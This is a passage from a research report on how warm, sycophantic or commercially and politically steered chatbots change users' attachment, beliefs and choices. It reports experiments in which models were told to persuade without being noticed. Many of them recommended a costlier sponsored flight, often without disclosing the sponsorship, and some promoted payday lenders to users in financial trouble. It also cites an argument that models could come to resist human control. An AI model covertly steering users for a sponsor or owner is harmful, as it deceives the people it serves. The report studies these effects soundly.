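In most of these experiments, people talked to a chatbot for a few minutes and answered questions straight afterwards. Real users come back for months, and a chatbot's initial appeal may fade over that time. The best evidence on longer use comes from two trials that Kirk and colleagues ran in the UK between April and June 2025. In one, people had conversations with a chatbot over four weeks, and in the other they had a single conversation. Both trials varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was.

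### How a steering vector sets the strength

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it at one layer changes everything the model computes afterwards:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

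The multiplier λ (lambda) is the strength: 0.5 adds half the vector, and −1 subtracts all of it.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more probable. They trained 32 vectors this way and picked one that greatly changed the model's manner while keeping its replies coherent.

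A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override it mid-conversation. When simulated users asked for a change of style ("act more like a tool"), models given written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. Participants therefore probably kept the version they started with.

The vector doesn't isolate a friendly tone, since it also brings claims of feeling and lived experience, and more sycophancy.

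### Who talked to what

In the longer trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised the subject (personal and emotional matters, or British policy debates) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, they randomised 1,506 people in the same way, but each person had only one conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

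People were not randomly assigned to the month-long trial or the single-conversation trial. Both groups came from the same pool of paid volunteers, but any difference between their results could have a cause other than how long they used the AI.

The table shows randomised comparisons of the two warm strengths (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1) in the four-week trial.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold, in points |
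|---|---|
| Chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| Chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| Chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| User felt understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Chatbot was more a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
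| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| AI assistants are conscious | +4.9 |

A comparison with an ordinary product would probably give smaller numbers, since few companies sell a deliberately cold chatbot.

### Less enjoyment, more attachment

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the month, ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting to like the cold versions rather than tiring of the warm ones. A company that tried a plainer chatbot in a short A/B test might drop it before users had got used to it.

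Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations, a sign of attachment, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the warm versions of the chatbot. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily deepening bond. Their feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week.

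Kirk and colleagues borrow addiction research's distinction between liking something and wanting it. They found that 23% of participants grew sadder about the conversations ending while enjoying them less. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. The same was true for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one.

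The researchers call this pattern "decoupled dependency", which sounds more clinical than the measurement behind it. The measurement depends only on the direction of two trend lines, so someone whose enjoyment slipped by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to dread the conversations and still missed them. Because average enjoyment of the warm chatbot fell and average sadness rose, more of its users would land in this group even if nobody was becoming dependent in any ordinary sense.

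At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once for the same pay, and about 44% said goodbye. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to do so after a month as after one conversation, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. It implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one conversation, so people were about 1.6 times as likely to do so after a month. The researchers did not randomise this comparison. The share who said goodbye didn't differ overall between warm and cold versions, because many users of the coldest version did so too. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

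Attachment, the sense of friendship, the wish for future companionship and the chatbot's appeal all peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The study compared only five strengths, so the true peaks could be some way above or below 0.5.

After a month, the warm chatbot had no measurable effect on people's wellbeing. The difference in emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) between its users and those of the cold chatbot was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. Loneliness and social connection didn't clearly change either. Users of the warm chatbot left each conversation in a slightly better mood, by 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank. People who spent the month on emotional subjects ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. An unrandomised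 comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that the policy group had improved and the emotional group hadn't changed.

Even so, the month left people more inclined to seek AI companionship. Someone then deciding whether to subscribe to a companion app would be keener to do so, despite having gained no lasting benefit from that month.

### What people came to believe about AI

The largest difference in the trial was in how people saw the chatbot. Average ratings differed by 14.5 points on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", which does not mean that 14.5% of users changed their minds. The average user still rated the chatbot closer to a tool. The difference was there after the first week and hardly changed after that.

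People who had used a warm version also said that AI assistants in general seemed more conscious during interactions (+11.0 points). They gave higher ratings (+4.9 points) on five questions about what AI is really like: whether it is conscious, has emotions, knows that it exists, feels upset by insults and feels pleased by thanks. Most participants still thought that AI is not conscious.

In the single-conversation trial, the difference on those five questions was only 0.9 points and could easily be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change beliefs about AI as a whole. But people in the four-week trial answered on the day of their last conversation, whereas the others answered a month after their only one. That one conversation may have changed their beliefs for a few days, too briefly to show up a month later. We also don't know whether the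 effect of the longer trial would have lasted through a month without the chatbot.

Belief that AI is conscious rose roughly linearly with steering strength, with no peak at 0.5. The warmest version shifted this belief even though people found it less appealing than the moderate one. The linear trend allows a rough estimate for real products. The two warm strengths average 0.75 and the two cold ones −0.75, so the 4.9-point difference between them corresponds to a distance of 1.5. The median model of 2025 had a strength of 0.28, which would put its users about one point above users of the unsteered model.

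The warm versions simulated emotion and claimed to have experiences, and the effect may have arisen because some users believed them. An equally friendly chatbot that never claimed to feel anything might have had a smaller effect, but the trial didn't include one.

Survey answers about consciousness are also hard to interpret. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a study in which most users were willing to attribute some degree of consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes believing a claim from only saying one agrees with it, and adds that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. Some people do seem to believe what they say. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* recounts that the biologist Richard Dawkins told Claude after three days of conversation,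 "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are."

### Should companies avoid building AI that seems conscious?

In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes a system that shows every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious. He expects that developers could build one within two or three years by combining existing techniques to give it a long memory, an empathetic personality, claims of subjective experience, and goals that look like its own. He considers the question of whether it is really conscious a distraction for now. He argues that nobody will be able to refute users who say their AI suffers, because nobody can observe another being's experience. He expects those users to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, which he thinks would divide societies further and draw concern away from people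 and animals.

He proposes building AI "for people; not to be a person". He says companies should not suggest that their AIs are conscious, and the AIs should not claim to feel shame or jealousy, or to want to live independently. He would also build in moments that remind users that they are talking to an AI.

Kirk and colleagues' results support one step in this argument, since a month with a chatbot that made such claims did raise belief in AI consciousness. They did not ask whether anyone had become more willing to grant AI rights, and a shift of five points among people who mostly remain unconvinced does not show that people will campaign for those rights. Suleyman also writes that seemingly conscious AI will arise only if someone engineers it, which is doubtful for the milder forms. When Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions, the replies became more cheerful even though the reward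 did not specify cheerfulness. Claims of feeling could become more common in the same way if users reward them.

The dispute is sharpest over model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to protect. Suleyman called it "premature, and frankly dangerous" in 2025. A year later he directed the criticism at Anthropic, which writes in its constitution for Claude that it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that a model trained on such a text may come to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and that people might then be unable to control it.

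Larissa Schiavo of Eleos, which works on AI welfare, replied to the first essay that "you can be worried about multiple things at the same time", according to *Industry Reacts to Microsoft's Warning on Seemingly Conscious AI*. She would study users' delusions and models' welfare side by side. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) explains why models' welfare might matter. If AIs are conscious and people believe they aren't, people may harm them by treating them as mere tools. Attributing consciousness too freely also has risks, but even a modest probability that AIs are conscious might justify precautions. The science is unlikely to settle the question before governments and companies have to decide.

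Another critic, in the forum post *Microsoft AI CEO's "Seemingly Conscious AI Risk"*, objects that a later paper Suleyman co-wrote lists Microsoft as every author's employer but does not call this a conflict of interest, even though AI companies would face heavy costs if they had to respect their models' welfare. This is a fair reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. Some companies also have the opposite incentive, because customers of companion apps pay for characters that seem alive.

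By November 2026 the two sides were closer than their language suggests. ynet's *זה יהיה חסר אחריות* (2026) reports that Suleyman called for developers to stop training a model if signs appeared that it could feel or suffer. Landymore's *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (2026) reports that he was open to rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness. Someone has to identify and look for those signs, which is much of what model welfare researchers want to do. But his design advice complicates the search. If a company trains a model to deny having feelings, its denials are no evidence about whether it has them. The same is true of claims to have feelings when a companion app trains its characters to make them.

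### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and MIT asked people to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They analysed data from 981 participants.

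The most publicised result is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The researchers didn't randomise the amount of use, so long conversations may make people lonely, or people who are having a lonely month may talk for longer. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so a change of season could explain both.

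The voice conditions come closer to testing the effect of a human-like manner. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, an increase of about 40%. Yet for a given amount of use, they were slightly less dependent on the engaging voice than on text, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. Adjusting for use weakens this comparison, because the voice itself led people to talk for longer, and people who spend six minutes a day with a voice may differ from those who spend six minutes typing. The advantage also faded among heavier users. Average use was just over five minutes a day and the maximum was 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend every evening with a companion.

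In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a second team (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that the first paper had left out. At the start and end of the trial, participants had said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a person. They could choose both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. These changes depended heavily on the subject of the daily conversations.

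| Daily subject | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Freely chosen | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The researchers assigned subjects at random, so the comparison between rows is better evidence of cause than the overall change, but a gap in the first column weakens it. Before anyone had started, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the impersonal group would have chosen AI, a difference that chance would rarely produce between groups of about 330. The trial enrolled 2,539 people and lost or excluded more than half of them. If people who disliked confiding in a machine dropped out of the personal group, those who stayed may also have been more inclined to warm to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting answers, which only partly solves this problem.

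They also ran two short experiments that avoid it. People recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather share it with an AI or a human stranger, and then talked for five minutes to one or the other, chosen at random. Among those who got the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who got the stranger. The shift occurred whichever partner they had wanted at first. People who had wanted the AI and got it enjoyed the conversation more than people who talked to a stranger, but those who had wanted a human and got the AI mostly did not. A model rated the AI's replies about equally empathetic in both groups.

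A stranger in a paid study is a weak comparison for an AI, and a friend might have done better. Still, the experiments and the month-long trial are consistent with Kirk and colleagues' finding on future companionship. People who confide in an AI become more willing to do it again, and this change starts in less than a month.

### Agreement and other people

Warmth and agreement rose together in Kirk and colleagues' chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that varied how much a chatbot agreed with users but kept its instructions about tone the same. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal decisions, mostly questionable ones such as ending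 a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People usually prefer to take such questions to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic version than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). They did not spend less time with other people, become more intellectually humble, or feel better understood by the people they knew.

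A single conversation was enough to change what people expected from a friend. In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version, then imagined raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). Neither effect is large. A further experiment with 1,099 people found no increase in blame after one conversation, which is evidence against the explanation that the chatbot had turned users against the people in their stories.

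The finding on social satisfaction is less certain than the paper's title implies. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the people without a chatbot didn't fill in the weekly surveys that included it. The sycophantic chatbot may therefore have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it by helping people see the other side of a quarrel.

Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood by the chatbot over the weeks, while Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt slightly more understood, especially by the sycophantic version. Agreement on personal dilemmas may keep its effect longer than warmth does, but that would not explain why participants also felt more understood by the neutral version. The two trials also differed in the model, the country and the topics people discussed, so it is unclear why their results conflict.

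When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was more useful. A company that ran the same short comparison would have seen this preference, but not the less welcome effects on how people saw their friends.

Users may also fail to notice some influences. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people exercise coaches with three levels of empathy over six weeks. Participants could hardly tell the coaches apart, yet their intention to follow the advice grew faster with the most empathetic one. The sample is far too small to settle anything, but the idea deserves a larger trial. Memory may be another such influence. Kirk and colleagues found that it made little difference to attachment,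 but in *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day experiment with 992 people, those who used personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from those who used a non-personalised one.

### Political and moral views over months

No published trial has compared the political or moral views of people who used an ordinary chatbot for months with those of similar people who didn't. The trials above mostly measured feelings, relationships and beliefs about AI, and none lasted more than six weeks.

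Velez and colleagues came closest on politics. Their participants used a chatbot for 12 weeks and were asked about basic income every week during the covert persuasion. But the trial was designed to test that persuasion, and everyone in it had a chatbot and was paid to use it. If ordinary use had slowly moved all the groups in the same direction, comparing the groups would not have shown it.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested deliberate persuasion rather than ordinary use. Its chatbot posed as a neutral ethics coach while following instructions to raise people's low ratings of an immoral act and lower their high ones. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer twice, so any such result depends heavily on the control group. Kirk and colleagues had participants discuss a moral dilemma with their chatbot every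 week for a month, at all five strengths, but have kept those results for a separate paper.

Companies hold years of real conversations, and researchers can search such records for changes in what people say. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that these logs are far more realistic than experiments but can't show what caused a change. A user whose messages grow more conservative over a year may have changed because of the chatbot, a new job or an election.

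A proper trial would be expensive, mainly because the effects could be small. Suppose six months of use moved opinions on some policy by one point out of 100, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 25 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 / 1)² = 9,800 people.

Such a study would need nearly 20,000 participants in two groups, one of which would have to avoid chatbots for six months. That group may be harder to recruit, because more than a billion people already use chatbots. Comparing two versions of the same assistant, one more agreeable than the other, would be easier. A company with an A/B testing system could do it by adding a few survey questions.

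## Can advertisers or owners steer users through the conversation?

Most of the influence described so far is a by-product of making a chatbot that people like. A company can also deliberately change what users buy or think, because an advertiser pays for it or because its owner wants people to hold a certain view. This is technically easy because one sentence in the system prompt can instruct a model to favour a product or political position.

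### Choosing a book with a sponsored chatbot

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) was a simple proof of concept in which a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 pushed people towards one of the products on offer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, early 2026) was a larger and more realistic test, in which 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, but the researchers later had to pay them its price instead.

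Software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. The researchers compared five ways of promoting the sponsored books.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
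| Chat, model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Each person in the chat versions talked to one of five recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded, so the ability isn't limited to one company's product.

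Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. People picked one slightly more often than that when a chat listed sponsored books first, but not significantly more often than when a search page put them at the top. The difference between chat and search was 4.4 percentage points, give or take about six, so placement in a chat could still have a small advantage. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people had a much larger effect. It raised sponsored choices by 34 points over placement alone, so about one person in three chose a sponsored book because of it.

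A gain of this size would be worth a lot to a company that earns commission. Suppose a bookshop pays the chatbot's maker 10% of each sale, which is 74 cents at the catalogue's average price of $7.40. If 34 more people in every 100 bought a sponsored book, the maker would earn about 25 cents more per shopping conversation, ten times the 2.5 cents that one ad view brought in earlier. Real customers would have to pay for the book, so the true gain would be smaller.

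### How the models persuaded

Models instructed to persuade wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They praised the sponsored books in emotional language and linked them to the reader's tastes, while giving the other books caveats or flat, brief descriptions. Outright false claims were rare.

Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had played down the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues didn't vary the models' techniques separately, so this pattern can't establish which of them worked. It is consistent, though, with the results when the models were instructed to be subtle. They described the other books more fully and personalised their pitches less, and sponsored choices fell by 20 percentage points to 40.7%. Salvi and colleagues write that even the subtle version doubled the rate of the placement-only versions, but 40.7% is 1.8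 times the rate for search and 1.5 times the rate for chat.

In the political experiments, chatbots persuaded mainly by adding factual claims. In this experiment, the sponsored descriptions were more confident and less analytical than the others. There are few facts to argue with when selling a novel, and a reader with no strong preference may be content with an enthusiastic recommendation. The experiment didn't compare a warm persuader with a plain one, so it doesn't show how much the chatbot's manner contributed.

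### Labels, detection and second thoughts

The labels and the warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have some effect, since the published standard errors imply that the reduction could plausibly be anything from about zero to 12 points. This comparison is also weaker than the one between persuasion and placement, because participants weren't randomly assigned to the labelled or unlabelled version. The researchers ran the labelled version in February with new participants, two weeks after the unlabelled one had finished.

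Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuading model reported any bias, as did 15% of those who talked to the subtle one. Those who noticed usually identified the right books. Even among people who had seen the warning and the labels, average detection accuracy was 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some of them may not have counted a labelled promotion as bias, in which case the figure understates how much they noticed.

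After choosing, participants could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions, 3.2 points in the chat with placement alone and 1.2 points in the search version. If about 35% had kept their book at first, a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their mind.

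Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction, because persuaded people valued their books as much as anyone else did. Indifference could also explain this result. About two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most of them can't have cared much which book they got. The sponsored books were also as good as the rest, so persuaded readers had little to regret. People choosing a mortgage might be harder to persuade, but they would lose more if they were steered to a bad one.

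### What this means for ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI's rules don't allow ads to influence ChatGPT's answers, so they exclude all three persuasion versions. None of the five versions matches ChatGPT's ordinary ads, which are labelled and appear below the answer. Placement in the chat comes closest, but its sponsored books were unlabelled and part of the recommendation itself. The experiment therefore shows what OpenAI would gain by breaking its rule, but gives little reason to think OpenAI's current ads steer people much.

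A newer ad format is harder to classify. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that in September 2026 OpenAI was testing "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. ChatGPT's own answers can stay independent while the advertiser's agent does the selling. The user knows who is paying, as in the labelled version of the book experiment, where more than half still chose a sponsored book. But that chatbot offered sponsored and unsponsored books side by side, and its users had not clicked on an ad first. People who choose to chat with a company's agent presumably expect it to recommend that company's products.

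### Recommending the more expensive flight

The books in that experiment were equally good, so it couldn't show whether a model would recommend something worse for the user. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* with 23 models acting as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested that the model favour airlines that paid the site a commission, but did not require it. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative.

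Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. When a user had already asked to book with an unsponsored airline, every model sometimes brought up the sponsored one. On average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. They made no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

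Many models recommended the expensive flight less often when the system prompt told them to act only in the customer's interest. But for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, the rate often rose above 90%.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Just Ask for a Table* with 12 models, ten with open weights and two from OpenAI. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternative $500 to $700, so a passenger who followed the recommendation to take the sponsored flight would pay about $750 more. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-3.5-turbo did so 61% of the time and GPT-4o 45%. The main finding holds in models that the original team had not tested, but the rates vary too much for one average to describe chatbots in general. A short request from the user for a neutral comparison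 nearly eliminated the effect.

The replication also showed that such percentages depend heavily on the model used to judge which flight each reply recommends. On the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored rate was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o-mini. In the team's first attempt the rate was under 5%, because the judging model used up its word limit before giving a verdict and the software recorded every case as unclear.

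A further test varied how much commission the site earned and how much money the user had. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model apparently followed the suggestion to favour certain airlines unless the user obviously couldn't afford them, rather than weighing the company's profit against the user's loss.

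This restraint disappeared when the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high interest. The system prompt told the models to promote the lenders, and the user said they were in financial trouble. Both OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all of their 100 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures count any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but a sample that small can't rule out an overcount of 10%, even if it contained no warnings. Most of the promotions would still be real at that rate. In the original study, the more recent GPT-5.1 recommended such lenders 71% of the time.

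Both studies show that models will readily recommend a bad deal, but neither involved human users. The book experiment shows that people will take a model's advice when the deal is neutral. Nobody has yet measured how many real customers would pay double for a flight because a chatbot recommended it. Customers can easily check prices, so the share could be much lower than 61%.

### Writing assistants with a slant

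A slanted chatbot can also shift opinions on public questions, even if it never argues with the user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions slanted its suggestions towards saying either that social media is good or that it is bad.

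The assistant shifted what people wrote by about half a standard deviation in whichever direction it leaned. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, less than half as much as they shifted the writing, so some people evidently accepted suggested sentences without adopting the views in them.

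Few participants noticed the slant. Among people whose own view the assistant contradicted, 30% said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those it agreed with. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the researchers chose a subject on which they expected few entrenched views. But the result matters for human-like design because this assistant changed opinions without a name, personality or conversation, using only grey text at the end of a sentence.

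A team including Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, who had also worked on the earlier study, later studied harder subjects, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. Those who saw a biased assistant's suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who did not. That would be nearly 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale, similar to the effect of a whole conversation with a persuasive chatbot. About three quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer like ChatGPT's warning about mistakes did not protect participants from this influence.

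People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted their opinions. This is evidence against one explanation Jakesch and colleagues had considered, that people infer their opinions from what they have just written. Reading an argument while forming an opinion may be enough to change it. However, these people chose to reject every suggestion, and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

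Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. That number may be enough in a close race, but the experiments measured opinions on issues just after people had written about them. The earlier persuasion experiments found that opinions of well-known candidates are harder to change, and most of the change fades within a month.

AI summaries in search engines can also steer users. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people read search results on four debated topics with an AI-written summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Their attitudes, intentions and policy preferences ended up closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page. Placement did matter for views on public issues, perhaps because the summary itself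 was slanted, whereas a book at the top of a list came with a neutral description.

### Owners who change the answers

A chatbot's owner could use a hidden instruction to do what the researchers did in these experiments. The best-known real cases concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. In July, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. Grok then named low birth rates instead.

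If xAI's account of the May incident is correct, the owner did not order the change. The incident still shows that one person with access to the system prompt can alter a chatbot's political answers for all its users at once. The July case is closer to owner-directed influence, because Musk publicly objected to a specific answer and the answer changed. But a single answer is weak evidence of a general shift, because a model can answer the same question differently from one hour to the next. To test for a general shift properly, researchers would need to ask a fixed set of political questions many times before and after an update.

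Such a test would show whether Grok's answers had changed, but not whether users' opinions had. To find that out, xAI would have to keep a random half of its users on the old version and survey both halves. The experiments with slanted assistants suggest there could be an effect, but their participants had to write or read about the subject on which the assistant was slanted, and most Grok users may never ask about birth rates. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion described earlier, opinions on basic income hardly moved, partly because there were few opportunities to influence them. This problem doesn't arise with a shopping assistant, because the customer raises the subject.

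An owner's reputation may also make it harder to steer users. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive if people perceived it as politically biased. Many people know Musk's politics, and he discusses Grok's answers in public. A quieter owner with the same aims might have more influence, and outsiders would find that influence harder to document.

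### Paid, ordered and unintended influence

The three kinds of influence differ in who wants them and in how outsiders could find out about them.

| | Paid by an advertiser | Ordered by an owner | Unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Commission or ad revenue | Political or personal aims | None; the company wants approval or return visits |
| What could reveal it | Contracts, system prompts, repeated tests of recommendations | System prompts, the same questions before and after an update | Tests of the model, experiments on users |
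| Evidence about models | Many follow a sponsorship suggestion at the user's expense | Grok's political answers have changed | Ordinary models agree with users more than people do |
| Evidence about users | A large effect on book choices in one session | Moderate effects of slanted assistants, none measured for a real owner's changes | Effects of agreement on confidence and quarrels, little on politics from ordinary models |

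The evidence of an effect on users is strongest for paid influence, but it comes from an experiment with an invented company. Researchers have found one form of unintended influence, excessive agreement, in ordinary commercial models, but its measured effects on opinions are mostly smaller or depend on special instructions.

Accidental influence can also become deliberate without any change to the product. A company may discover that its chatbot's flattery keeps subscribers and decide to leave it in. An outsider reading the conversations would see no difference. Only the company's internal records, such as the messages about HH that OpenAI's staff described to reporters, could show when the company learned of the effect.

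Users are bad at spotting all three kinds of influence. They took slanted suggestions for balanced ones and sycophantic chatbots for unbiased ones, and most missed the sponsored pitches. Warning them doesn't necessarily help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about real conflicts. A label warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong made people trust it less and think it less objective, but didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

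An auditor has an advantage over any single user, because steering that is invisible in one conversation shows up in many. Suppose an honest shopping assistant recommends a certain brand 20% of the time, and a paid instruction raises this to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78 conversations

with each version. Software could run those in an afternoon. The harder part is getting an honest version to compare with, since the company that sells the steered assistant may be the only one that has it.

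## What reduces the incentive or its effects?

An audit can reveal steering, but it doesn't change the product or the company's reasons for building it that way. Companies can change how they train a model or design the app around it, users can change what they ask for, and governments can restrict what companies sell. Experiments have tested some training methods and some instructions users can give. There is much less evidence on product features such as break reminders, and most laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects on users.

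### Changing what a company trains and tests for

A company can reduce the flattery a model learns from ratings by giving those ratings less weight. In Meta's experiment, the model trained with a smaller weight on heart reactions lost much less helpfulness but received fewer hearts. Giving ratings less weight can't remove flattery the model learned earlier from example replies. In the open models Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began.

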